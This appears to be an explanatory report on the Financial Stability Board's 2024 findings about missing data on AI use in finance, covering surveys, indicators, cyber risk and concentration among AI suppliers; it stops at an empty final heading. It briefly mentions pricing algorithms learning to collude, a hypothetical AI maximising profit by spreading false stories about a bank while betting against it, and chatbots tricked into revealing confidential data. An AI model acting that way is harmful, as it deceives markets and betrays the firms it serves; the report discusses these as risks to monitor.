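# Klaas Knot's Financial Stability Board on missing data about AI in finance, and what followed

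## What the 2024 report found and recommended

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system and tries to get its members to act on them. It coordinates the work of national financial authorities (central banks, supervisors and regulators) and of the bodies that each set international standards for one part of finance, such as the Basel Committee for banks. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, set it up in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. On 14 November 2024 the FSB published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the spread of AI among banks, insurers and investment firms could endanger the financial system as a whole. One of its central findings was that the authorities had too little data on how financial firms use AI to judge the danger properly.

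### The FSB and its chair

The FSB does not supervise firms and cannot give orders to the authorities that do. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (FSB, 2012) makes the Plenary its only decision-making body. There, officials from 24 countries and jurisdictions sit with representatives of organisations such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and they adopt the FSB's reports by consensus. None of this creates legal obligations. The FSB's articles of association (FSB, 2013) let members recuse themselves from decisions that do not fit their legal or policy frameworks, and a notice at the front of the AI report repeats that the FSB's decisions "shall not be binding".

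The FSB's influence comes from its members' commitments to implement international financial standards and undergo peer reviews, and from its reports to the G20 on how well they keep those commitments. But the AI report set no standard that a peer review could check countries against.

Klaas Knot, president of the Dutch central bank from 2011 to 2025, chaired the FSB when the report came out. The chair presides over the Plenary, oversees a small secretariat in Basel and acts as the FSB's principal spokesperson, within the Plenary's directions. Knot therefore spoke for the report, but the wording is the FSB's. His term began on 2 December 2021 and was due to end on 1 December 2024 (FSB, 2021), but the members extended it, and he left on 30 June 2025. In November 2026 the Netherlands nominated him for president of the European Central Bank (Darroch, 2026, *Netherlands nominate Klaas Knot to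 succeed ECB president Lagarde*).

### Knot's view in July 2024

On 11 July 2024, four months before the report, Knot gave a speech called *The AI adventure* at an IMF and World Bank meeting in Moldova. He said AI was "neither the great villain nor the great saviour of our time" (Knot, 2024), but he leaned towards the optimists, calling for "a slightly more American attitude" and warning against stifling innovation. He thought regulators who welcomed a technology still had to monitor its risks, and he described this monitoring as his own focus as chair.

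The FSB was then updating a 2017 paper on AI, and Knot expected the old risks of concentration, reliance on third parties, herding, and hard-to-explain model results to appear again. He found them "strikingly similar to traditional financial risks", which gave him some comfort because authorities already had frameworks for assessing concentration and third-party dependence. He worried more that AI might connect firms in new ways. Autonomous trading programs could interact and produce new kinds of market movements, and he mentioned studies in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together without communicating. He also had the impression that the many AI applications on offer rested on "only a handful of models, perhaps just three or four".

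Knot called the FSB's work at that stage "purely analytical". The FSB was not developing policy options or coordinating the standard-setting bodies. He did not raise the lack of data on AI use.

### Four vulnerabilities

In the report, the FSB singled out four vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in the financial system that can turn a shock into a wider disruption. Something other than AI may cause the shock, such as a power cut or a rumour about a bank, but the way firms use AI then affects how far the disruption spreads.

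One vulnerability is dependence on third parties and the concentration of suppliers. Few financial firms build large AI models themselves. Most adapt models that technology companies have already trained and rent computing power from cloud companies, which depend on a few chip makers. When many firms rely on the same supplier, a failure there can interrupt services at all of them at once. The FSB thought concentration was most serious in chips and least serious in model training, where several companies competed. The damage from a failure depends on the service's criticality (how badly its failure would impair a firm's viability, critical operations or legal obligations) and its substitutability (how easily and quickly the firm could replace it).

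Market correlation means that many firms behave alike because they use similar models or data. They may then sell the same assets or refuse the same kind of loan together, and a shock can hit a whole segment of the market "as if it were a single institution". Model developers often keep their training data secret, so two firms can depend on the same data without knowing it. The FSB also recognised that firms might use AI to tailor strategies to each client, which would make the market more varied.

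AI gives cyber attackers better tools and more points of entry. A successful attack on a payment system, or on another service that is hard to replace, could stop transactions and weaken confidence, and so drain funding from firms that were not attacked. In a survey the FSB cited, most central-bank security experts expected generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to bring more benefits than risks. But the FSB thought attackers might gain more in the short run, because they work without the guardrails that banks observe.

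The remaining vulnerability combines model risk, data quality and governance. A bank that cannot explain how a model produces its results, or find out what data went into it, will be slow to notice and correct errors. Such errors may be more likely in a crisis, when several banks could misjudge their risks at the same time and act on the mistake.

The FSB also raised, in less detail, concerns about fraud, disinformation, and AI systems that pursue their goals by unacceptable means. Its example of the last was a system that maximises profit by spreading false stories about a bank while betting that the bank's shares will fall.

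### What authorities could not see

The FSB could explain how each vulnerability might work but had much less information on how large any of them was. Some national authorities had data on the use of AI models at the firms they regulate, the FSB wrote, but these tended to be "irregular snapshots" of "narrow sets of institutions". Irregular surveys are a poor guide to trends, and an authority can learn little about small insurers from a survey of large banks. The available figures conflicted even on how many financial firms used AI at all.

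Authorities had even less information about firms that were more lightly regulated or outside their reach. For example, the FSB noted that a few hedge funds claim to run strategies based solely on AI, but information about what hedge funds actually do is scarce.

Rapid change makes all of this worse because an authority's data goes out of date sooner. The FSB's previous report on AI dated from 2017. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within two years several of the largest financial firms had presented applications for investment advice and price discovery built on large language models, the technology behind such chatbots. An authority that surveys its firms every three years could completely miss a shift that large. Some evidence also suggested that firms can move quickly from trying out AI to using it in their operations, so a survey answer of "experimenting" may not stay accurate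 for long.

By 2024 lenders, insurers and asset managers were already using AI in core business such as credit decisions, claims processing and portfolio management. The FSB could not establish whether AI was central to this work or merely helped with it, or how much the firms depended on outside suppliers to continue it. Suppose two banks report using a language model from the same company, one to summarise internal documents and the other to approve loans. If the supplier fails for a day, the first bank is inconvenienced, but the second may have to stop lending. A simple count of AI users would not show this difference. The FSB similarly found that language models could make market correlation much worse if firms use them to form investment strategies, but would hardly affect it if firms use them to draft documents and look things up.

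If an authority cannot measure a vulnerability, it also cannot tell whether its rules are containing it. In many countries, rules on third-party risk require each firm to examine its suppliers and keep an inventory of them. Every firm can comply while all of them depend on the same supplier, and the authority will discover this only if it combines the inventories. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far. The FSB thought these could help against AI-driven correlation, but it also wanted better data, because correlation builds up across firms and an authority has to spot it early to act on it.

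There was a fair case in 2024 that the data gap was not urgent. The FSB found that firms used AI mostly for internal operations and compliance, that uses which brought in new revenue were rare, and that many firms preferred simple models and tools that support human decisions. Knot's point about familiar risks and existing frameworks also supports this view. This reassuring picture may well have been accurate, but the authorities had no good way to check it, because much of it came from talks with the industry and the rest from the patchy evidence that the FSB was complaining about.

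### The three recommendations

The FSB addressed its three recommendations to itself, the standard-setting bodies and national authorities. It presented all three as steps these bodies "may wish to" take.

1. Consider ways to address gaps in the data and information they need to monitor AI use in the financial system and to assess what it means for financial stability. The suggested means are periodic and one-off surveys on adoption and uses, reporting by regulated firms, and public disclosures. Authorities might also talk more with financial firms, AI developers, other suppliers and academics.
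2. Assess whether current regulation and supervision adequately address the vulnerabilities in the report, both domestically and internationally. The one concrete suggestion is to consider how sector-specific rules affect fair competition between sectors, and between established firms and newcomers such as fintech companies.
3. Consider ways to strengthen their capabilities for overseeing the rules that apply to AI in finance. The FSB proposed coordination across borders and sectors, and offered to consider helping its members share information and good practices. This might need authorities from outside finance, such as those responsible for data and privacy. As a separate effort, financial authorities could use AI tools in their own supervision, which the field calls SupTech.

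This language is weak, especially in the first and third items, where authorities may wish to consider ways to act. An authority could follow that advice fully by considering the matter and then doing nothing. The FSB set no deadline, specified no minimum set of data and asked nobody to report back. It also did not suggest that authorities in different countries ask their firms the same questions, which is surprising for a body that exists to coordinate them. The second item has a firmer verb, but an authority would need the data from the first to do much with it.

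The FSB (2024) used stronger wording in its press release of the same day, which says the report "calls on" authorities to do these things. In the press release, the third item is to enhance their capabilities, without the words "consider ways". Readers who know the recommendations only from the press release will think them firmer than they are. The report's softer wording is probably due partly to the way the FSB works. A text that needs the consent of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from two dozen jurisdictions is unlikely to commit any of them to a new data collection, and Knot had already made clear in July that the FSB was not working on policy options.

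Knot wrote to the G20 leaders the day after publication. In the letter (FSB, 2024), he listed the AI vulnerabilities and promised that the FSB would continue to monitor AI use and assess whether existing frameworks were sufficient. He did not mention that authorities lacked good data for either task.

In *How is the water?*, his last address as chair, given in Madrid on 12 June 2025, Knot (2025) demanded "better data" on non-bank finance, the investment funds and other firms that provide credit or invest without being banks. He argued that gaps in this data often hide vulnerabilities from authorities until it is too late. The argument fits AI just as well, but Knot did not apply it to AI. He mentioned AI once, as a technology whose full impact was only beginning to show, and spoke of the risks of technology in general, including the speed of adoption and the concentration of services in a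 few providers. He also reminded his audience that recommendations reduce systemic risk only when they are implemented.

The Plenary had met in Madrid the day before and confirmed Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, as chair for three years from 1 July 2025 (FSB, 2025). Bailey already led the FSB's task force on non-bank data. By August 2026 he was telling the G20 that the cyber risk from the most advanced AI models was the FSB's most immediate concern, according to Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat*.

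## How authorities collect data on AI use, and what each method misses

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB how authorities could monitor AI adoption in finance and the vulnerabilities that come with it. The FSB sent its members a questionnaire early that year, while Knot was still chair. It published the results under Bailey on 10 October, in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation.

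A large majority of the respondents gathered some data on AI adoption. Surveys of firms were the most common method, followed by research on public sources. Over a third of those with supervisory powers had supervisory reporting that covered AI. Fewer than half of all respondents collected data annually, and none did so more often. They monitored AI-related vulnerabilities even less, and few had any data on market correlation. The true position may be a little worse, because several of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions did not respond, and authorities with no data had little reason to respond.

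### Surveys of firms

Authorities can use surveys to ask firms directly what they use AI for and how they control the risks, and can send the same questions to banks, insurers and fund managers. In 2025 Italy's authorities set out to survey every market participant they supervise. But surveys cost money to run. A small majority of those the FSB heard about were also voluntary, and the firms that answer a voluntary survey may differ from those that don't.

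Many firms did not answer the UK surveys on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. For *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, sent a questionnaire to almost 300 firms. Of the 106 that replied, two thirds already used machine learning. For the second survey, published under the same title in 2022, they sent the questionnaire to 168 firms. Of the 71 that replied, 72% used or developed machine learning. The FSB quoted the rise from 67% to 72% in a footnote to its 2024 report and warned that 63% of firms had not responded to the first survey and 58% had not responded to the second.

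So many firms did not reply that the two surveys alone cannot show whether adoption among the firms approached rose, stayed level or fell. In 2022, 72% of the 71 firms that replied, or 51 firms, used or developed machine learning. By our calculation, adoption among all 168 firms approached was 30% if none of the 97 that did not reply used or developed it, and 88% if all of them did. The same calculation for 2019 gives a range of about 25% to 88%.

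The Bank of England and FCA thought that firms already working with machine learning might be more likely to respond to their 2022 survey, which would put the true figure below 72%. The survey is also a much better guide to large banks than to the rest of the industry, because response rates varied widely by type of firm. The response rate was 70% among the firms the Bank approached, mainly banks, insurers and market infrastructure, but only 21% among those the FCA approached, which included fund managers, brokers, consumer lenders and payment companies. No small fintech firms or start-ups replied.

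The survey questions also changed. The 2019 figure of 67% describes firms that already used machine learning, while the second survey's 72% includes firms still developing it. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) splits the 72% into 58% using the technology and 14% planning to. If the 2019 answers meant actual use, the share of respondents using machine learning fell from 67% to 58% between the first two surveys. The 2024 survey asked about AI, a broader term than machine learning.

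The Bank of England and FCA published their latest results in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, and that the regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and the scope limit comparison with earlier years. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) describes an open, voluntary survey that all firms could complete online. Because the invitation was open, there is no short list of firms approached from which to calculate a useful response rate. The published method for 2024 gives the number of replies but not the number of firms approached.

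| UK survey | What the headline figure counts | Share of respondents | Replies | Possible range among firms approached (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Using machine learning | 67% | 106 of almost 300 | 25% to 88% |
| 2022 | Using or developing machine learning | 72% | 71 of 168 | 30% to 88% |
| 2024 | Using AI | 75% | 118 | Unknown |
| 2026 | Using AI | 86% | 196 | Unknown |

The headline figure also doesn't show how unevenly firms use AI. Wraight (2026) writes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that almost half of the firms in the 2026 survey reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most held 43% of all systems.

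### Supervisory reporting

Supervisors can require firms to answer, and can ask for more detail than firms would give in a voluntary questionnaire. Mandatory reporting could fill many of the gaps that surveys leave, but fewer authorities use it. Several authorities without it told the FSB that they rely on continuing contact with the firms they supervise, and some hold workshops on selected uses of AI. None of these methods covers firms outside the supervisor's remit, which include most AI suppliers and some of the hedge funds that the FSB worried about in 2024.

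Many authorities already receive reports on suppliers and operational incidents, and some of these reports concern AI, but FSB members found the information about AI hard to identify. For example, if firms must report which service failed but not what ran on it, the supervisor learns of a cloud outage without learning that a lending model went down with it. Some authorities were reviewing whether they needed to collect data on AI separately.

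Authorities also learn little from each other's figures. Only just over half of the supervisors that collect data on AI publish even aggregate findings.

### Industry outreach

Authorities can learn things from talking to firms that they cannot learn from a form, such as why a bank abandoned a project or what its staff do when a model gives a strange answer. In 2021 the US banking agencies invited public comment on AI and received about 100 letters from financial firms, technology companies, trade associations and others. The Bank of England and the FCA launched a forum in 2020 that met quarterly with industry and academics. The IMF held confidential talks with market participants and AI vendors for its October 2024 report on financial stability.

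The FSB found that firms may hold back detail when competitors and the public can hear them. Confidential talks avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot check what the firms said. Outreach also takes a lot of staff time and is hard to repeat in the same form, so it is a poor way to measure trends.

An authority that consults firms must also consider their interests. In late 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, held roundtables with both. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported that participants saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. They may be right, but they would also have to comply with any such rules. The PRA planned to repeat the sessions in 2026 and to widen its conversations beyond regulated firms. The FCA's *AI in financial services*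 (2026) draws on outreach, supervisory work and testing schemes to give examples of good and poor practice. These examples are useful to compliance departments, but an authority cannot use them to measure how common either kind of practice is.

### Public and vendor data

Public data costs financial firms nothing extra, and some of it arrives quickly. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. In June 2024, 4.7% of all US firms used at least one of five AI technologies to produce goods or services, and the figure for finance was below 6.7%, according to the FSB. The UK survey of that year reported a much higher figure, 75%, but the US survey covered businesses of every kind, many of them small, and its question left out AI that a firm used for its own administration or marketing.

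In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function. The measured rate for all firms jumped from about 10% to 17%, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributed to the wording rather than a surge in use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at 19.8% nationally and 33.9% in finance and insurance by 3 May 2026. Because the question changed, the rise from under 6.7% to 33.9% can't be read as growth alone. The earlier rise from 4.7% to about 10% is better evidence of growth because the question stayed the same. It shows a real increase among US firms in general, whereas the first two UK surveys can't show one for British finance.

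The Census Bureau also asks firms about their plans for the next six months. At the start of 2025 about 9% planned to use AI, and by the end of June actual adoption was in line with that, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted. Asking about intentions can therefore give some warning of adoption. But the survey's adoption rate counts firms, so a small broker has the same weight as a giant bank, which makes the rate less useful for monitoring financial stability. The FSB also found the survey's coverage of the largest financial institutions uneven.

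Other public sources, such as patents, are proxy indicators, which measure something related to AI use when direct data are missing. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of their applications levelled off in the last three of those years, while language models were spreading through finance. Patent counts can miss this kind of adoption because a bank that rents a model has no need to patent it.

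Company disclosures are another source of data. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large US companies on a scale from no mention of AI to deep integration. Among financial companies, the share with no mention fell from 52.9% in 2021 to 3.8% in 2025, when 67.9% were in a pilot phase. The share with deep integration fell from 9.4% to 3.8% in the last year of the data. The percentages imply about 53 companies, so this is a drop from five companies to two. It may reflect how they described their AI rather than what they did with it. Firms whose strategy depends on AI also have reason to say little about it.

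Suppliers also run surveys, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that 99% of UK financial firms used AI in a survey by Finastra, which sells software to banks. The UK regulators' figure for the same year was 86%, and even their sample probably over-represented firms that use AI.

### Definitions, cost and criticality

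FSB members gave three main reasons why they struggle to collect good data by any method. One is that they do not agree on what counts as AI. Some authorities use the definition from the OECD or the EU's AI Act, others have their own, and a few have none. In 2024 the Bank of England and FCA defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, which could include much ordinary software.

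The FSB found that firms also differ in whether they report a model they bought and then modified in-house as third-party or internally developed. Suppose two banks buy the same model and each modifies it to read loan applications. If only one reports it as third-party, an authority that adds up the answers will count one bank as dependent on the supplier when there are two.

A stricter definition would only partly help. In their 2022 survey, the Bank of England and FCA counted an application as external if a third party had done most of the development or deployment, but warned that the line between internal and external was blurring. Under that rule, both banks might correctly answer "internal", and the survey would miss their shared supplier. To measure dependence, an authority has to ask which outside components an application needs to run.

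The second obstacle is that both the firm and the authority need staff for the work, and the authority often has to go back to firms to find out what their answers mean. AI suppliers also hold some of the most useful information, and financial authorities often have no power to question them.

Criticality is the hardest to judge. It depends on how the AI fits into the firm's operations and on how many other firms need the same model, supplier or training data. A firm can assess the first but not the second. The UK surveys ask firms to rate the materiality of their own AI systems, or roughly their impact on the business. Firms rated 16% of systems as high in 2024 and about 7% in 2026, yet Wraight reported that the number of such systems had grown. Firms had evidently added many more minor tools than important ones, and an authority that watched only the percentage would have thought the exposure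 was shrinking.

### Design criteria and the burden on firms

The FSB recommended five features for any data collection, where feasible:

1. Relevance: the data should correspond to the vulnerabilities in the 2024 report.
2. Representativeness: they should cover firms of different sizes, activities and regulatory status.
3. Alignment: authorities should use established definitions where they can.
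4. Timeliness: they should collect data at regular intervals and adapt as the technology changes.
5. Sensitivity to burden: requests should be in proportion to the risk and make use of existing reports.

An authority cannot have all of these in full. The US Census Bureau gets broad and frequent data because it asks very little about AI, too little to assess criticality. The UK regulators ask far more, but they survey only every two or three years, and in 2026 only 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on AI agents. Alignment and timeliness also conflict. Keeping a question fixed makes answers comparable over time but misses new technology, and both countries broke their series when they updated the wording. An authority could ask both the old and new questions for a round or two, though this would make the form longer.

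The main trade-off is that broader and more frequent data collection places a greater burden on firms. A compulsory annual survey of every firm would remove most of the non-response problem, but it would take up staff time at small firms. Authorities told the FSB that data collection is resource-intensive for both authorities and firms, but the FSB's discussion of the obstacles does not estimate the cost, so it is hard to know whether one more form would be a nuisance or a serious expense.

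UK regulators face pressure both to address AI risks and to support innovation. When the Bank of England and FCA designed the 2022 survey, they considered the legal principle that regulation should be proportionate. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about AI risks in finance, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a request on 28 January for a plan to enable safe AI-driven innovation and for annual reports on how supervision supports innovation and growth.

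How much reporting is justified depends largely on which firms pose the risk. If the heaviest users do, an authority can require a short annual return from a few dozen large firms, which have compliance staff to complete it, and exempt the rest. The concentration of AI systems in ten UK firms supports this approach. But if hundreds of small lenders rely on the same model, exempting them would hide the concentration the authority is looking for. Requiring a short return from large firms and a random sample of small ones would cover both cases at moderate cost. The authority would still need follow-up interviews, because it cannot establish criticality from a few questions.

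The FSB's members similarly proposed cutting surveys to a few high-value questions and sharing data between regulators of different sectors. The FSB also saw merit in adding AI questions to existing collections. Most respondents planned to expand their data collection, and their plans included standardised reporting requirements. The UK's 2026 survey, its first since then, was still voluntary.

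## Choosing indicators for each vulnerability

An authority that wants a short questionnaire has to choose a few indicators. The FSB's 2025 report suggests dozens and divides them into direct indicators, which measure the subject of interest itself, and proxy indicators, such as patent counts.

For AI adoption, the most useful direct indicator is an inventory of AI uses, broken down by financial activity, type of AI and materiality. The share of firms using AI is easier to collect, but it means little without a similar breakdown. In the UK's 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that completed the full version had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, DIGIT reports. An authority that asked only whether firms used agents would have learned only the first figure and probably worried too much.

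The proxies for adoption include job postings, spending on technology, patents and the text of company filings. Job postings show which banks are hiring people to build AI, but like patents they miss AI that a bank buys. Public accounts include technology spending, but that figure also covers laptops and data storage. The FSB advises authorities to look at several proxies together. This works best when the proxies have different weaknesses, so agreement between patents and job postings adds little assurance.

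### Market correlation

There are only proxies for market correlation. The FSB notes that direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact or stress test results, are not currently available.

The most practical proxy is the number of firms that use each popular model or source of training data, which shows where similar behaviour could arise. But funds that use the same model can take opposite sides of a trade if they give it different instructions. Funds may also trade alike when they use different models, because the developers used the same data.

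Authorities can also ask how much freedom AI systems have in important markets, since people have less chance to interrupt a sell-off when trading is automated. In the 2026 survey, no more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, or expected to within the next year. That is reassuring about agents at those firms, but the figure doesn't cover older trading algorithms or funds that did not take part.

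The remaining proxy is a statistical link between AI adoption and price movements, but such a link doesn't show that AI caused the movements. Suppose ten funds sell the same bonds within an hour of an inflation report. They may share an AI model, but they have also read the same report and may have similar risk limits. To attribute the sales to the model, an authority would have to know what the funds would have done without it. Comparing them with funds that don't use AI is a poor substitute, because funds that trade fast may be more likely both to adopt AI and to move together anyway. The authority often doesn't know which funds use AI to trade. A relationship estimated in calm markets may also not hold in a crisis, when the authority most needs it.

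Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, partly avoided this problem by comparing trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Outages at OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, usually have nothing to do with the stock market, so investors lose access to the tool at more or less random moments. The FSB cited an earlier working-paper version of the study as an example of a promising method.

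Cheng and colleagues studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during them, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. The effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during an outage, and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that trade in and out quickly, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). One would expect this pattern if investors were using ChatGPT to digest news. Returns also varied less during outages, and trades moved prices less. In the working paper, Cheng and colleagues also reported narrower gaps between buying and selling prices. They interpreted these changes as a drop in trading by well-informed investors, and found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative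 in the long run.

The study is good evidence that enough investors relied on ChatGPT to affect the market even in early 2023. It does not measure how correlated their trades were, because volume would fall by the same amount whether the missing trades were all purchases or an even mix of purchases and sales. To test for herding, researchers would have to check whether investors' trades become less alike when ChatGPT goes down.

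Later work addresses that question more directly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that individual investors' trading volume, measured in five-minute intervals, fell by 5.6% during outages. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a theoretical model in which language models bring more information into trading but also cause investors to make the same mistakes. In the model, markets first become more efficient as adoption spreads, then less so. If the model is right, an authority can't infer from the benefits found in 2023 that much wider use would be safe. In 2025, the FSB still saw little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlation affects market outcomes.

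### Cyber risk

The FSB proposes counting AI-related attacks on the financial sector by type. Attackers can tamper with a model's training data, for example, or feed a chatbot instructions that make it reveal confidential information. Two separate counts would cover incidents inside firms, such as an employee pasting client data into an outside AI tool, and incidents at suppliers. The FSB published a common format for reporting incidents in April 2025, which could make the figures comparable between countries.

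These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and linked to AI. The victim of a convincing fake email can rarely tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. A rise in reports may also mean firms have become better at noticing attacks. The supplier count is probably the most useful for financial stability, because one incident at a supplier can affect many firms at once.

Authorities can also ask firms how they rate the risks. In the UK's 2026 survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. These answers are easy to collect and may show a change before incident reports do, but news coverage also influences them.

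The FSB also suggests keeping a register of how firms use AI in their defences. Without one, an authority would see how AI is changing attacks but not how it is changing defence.

### Model risk and misaligned systems

Supervisors already examine how individual banks build and check their models, and the FSB suggests adding up their findings. If examiners record whether each problem concerns explainability, testing or data, the totals can show that many banks share a weakness that looked minor at each of them. But the totals also depend on how many examinations supervisors do and what they look for, so an authority should at least divide the number of findings by the number of examinations.

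Two other indicators are the share of AI models in firms' model inventories and the degree to which AI systems make decisions without a person. In the UK's 2024 survey, the Bank of England and FCA found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure for broadly autonomous agents is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than of uses.

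Written policies are a weak indicator of governance. In 2026, 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, yet only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had trouble applying their usual principles of model risk management to models from outside suppliers.

The FSB could not identify a specific indicator for misaligned AI systems, which it considers a governance problem. It defines misalignment as a system's objectives, outputs or decisions diverging from the standards its developers or users intended. It suggests that authorities review firms' model inventories and risk management, especially the share of critical systems "not calibrated to operate within legal, regulatory, and ethical boundaries". This last measure is nearly circular, because an authority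 would already have to know how to recognise such systems to count them.

The definition has changed as well. In 2024 the FSB described misaligned systems as those that fail to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. Suppose a trading firm builds a system to manipulate prices, and it does so. The system is misaligned under the 2024 wording, but arguably not under the 2025 definition, because it does what its developer intended. An authority would need to decide whether to count systems that break the rules or systems that depart from their owners' wishes.

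### The generative AI supply chain

Authorities have made the most progress on third-party dependencies, largely because they already had rules and reports on outsourcing. To choose indicators here, they need to know where in the supply chain a failure could start. The FSB divides the chain for generative AI into five layers:

1. Hardware: the specialised chips used to train and run models. This was still the most concentrated layer in 2025, with Nvidia, AMD, Intel and TSMC among its main companies.
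2. Computing infrastructure: mainly cloud services. A few global companies dominate, partly because data centres are expensive to build and customers find it costly to leave.
3. Training data: some of it is public, but much belongs to particular companies. Those with many users collect more data, improve their services with it and so attract more users.
4. Pre-trained models: large models that a developer trains and many customers then adapt. The cost of training keeps out newcomers, although open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, have made entry easier.
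5. User-facing applications: the products that staff and customers use. Concentration varies a lot from one kind of product to another.

How fast a failure spreads depends on the layer where it starts. When a cloud service goes down, the applications running on it may stop at once. If a chip maker stops deliveries, existing data centres keep running, and financial firms may notice only months later that computing power has become scarce or expensive. Most of these firms have no contract with the chip maker but depend on it through their cloud company, so the chip maker is an nth party, a supplier further up the chain.

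Some companies operate in several layers, selling chips, cloud services and models together. A bank that replaces one model with another on the same cloud still depends on that cloud's provider. An authority that counts suppliers separately in each layer will therefore underestimate how much depends on a single company.

Open-weight models reduce this dependence because a bank can run them on its own machines. But the bank may have no contract with the developer, so a register based on contracts would not include the model, even though every bank that downloaded it would share its flaws. The FSB therefore wants firms to look beyond traditional outsourcing.

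### Four tests of a dependency

The FSB's 2023 toolkit on third-party risk gives authorities four things to assess: criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. None necessarily poses a systemic risk alone, but together they can when a service fails.

How critical an AI service is depends on the firm, and changes as the firm relies on it more or finds alternatives. The best indicator is a register of critical AI services and the companies that supply them. Authorities can also use documents that banks already prepare, such as their plans for surviving a crisis or being wound up, and their maps of what each critical operation depends on. Banks then don't have to fill in another form, though a plan written before the bank adopted an AI service won't cover it. Most authorities that measure criticality rely on the firms' own judgement, and a firm may underrate a tool that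 its staff have gradually become unable to work without.

Authorities can measure concentration by counting the critical AI services that depend on one supplier or on a group of closely connected suppliers. Market share is easier to find, but it mixes important services with minor ones. To count accurately, authorities have to recognise the same supplier when firms' registers list it under different company names. The FSB also suggests measuring how much firms depend on AI services from particular countries or regions, which would matter if a government restricted access.

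The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth. Public rankings of language models compare price and performance, so they can show that an equally good model is on sale, but not how quickly a given bank could use it. The bank might have to sign a contract, connect its data, rewrite its instructions to the model and test the results again. Its estimates of switching time and cost are much more informative than rankings, provided it has tried the switch.

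Systemic relevance concerns the effect on the financial system as a whole. The proposed indicators are the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations depend on third-party AI, and the share of the sector's assets held by firms with this dependence. An asset share gives large banks their proper weight, but it can understate the importance of a small firm that processes payments for the rest of the sector.

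### What surveys show about suppliers

The UK surveys are among the richest public sources on these questions. The Bank of England and FCA reported that third parties had implemented 33% of firms' reported AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18%. The top three cloud suppliers made up 73%, slightly less than in 2022.

The survey asked each firm to list its top three suppliers, so these last figures are shares of mentions and are not weighted by firm size. The FSB describes the cloud figure as a share of "cloud usage", which the survey did not measure. The jump for models still suggests growing concentration, probably due in part to the spread of large language models, which few companies can afford to develop.

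In 2024, firms rated about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, the same share as for AI uses overall. In the 2026 survey, they rated only about 7% of all systems as highly material. Third parties supplied 39% of all systems but 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35% two years earlier. These figures imply that firms rated roughly 10% of third-party systems as highly material, compared with 5% of those built in-house. The rate for third-party systems therefore fell from 16% to 10%, even though third parties' share of highly material systems rose. The respondents changed between the surveys, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

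The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships reported in 2026. For models, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms in its survey used OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic, so at least 33% used both OpenAI and Google. Using both could make switching easier, but a firm that writes code with one model and answers customers with the other may not have a tested substitute for either.

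Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for internal ones, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a UK industry group discussed suppliers' ability to change their products at short notice and firms' limited control over this. A faulty update could make the same model worse at many banks without causing an outage for them to report.

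Evidence from elsewhere is more limited but similar. The FSB reports that most Swiss firms surveyed in 2022 and 2024 used outside AI suppliers, and many smaller institutions relied on them entirely. In 2024, over 90% of the Swiss respondents that used AI had chatbots from AI companies. Many Japanese firms surveyed that year also bought AI from vendors, and some used open-source software to limit their reliance on particular suppliers. The smaller Swiss institutions' reliance on outside suppliers is a reason to include small firms in surveys.

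### An invented example with five banks

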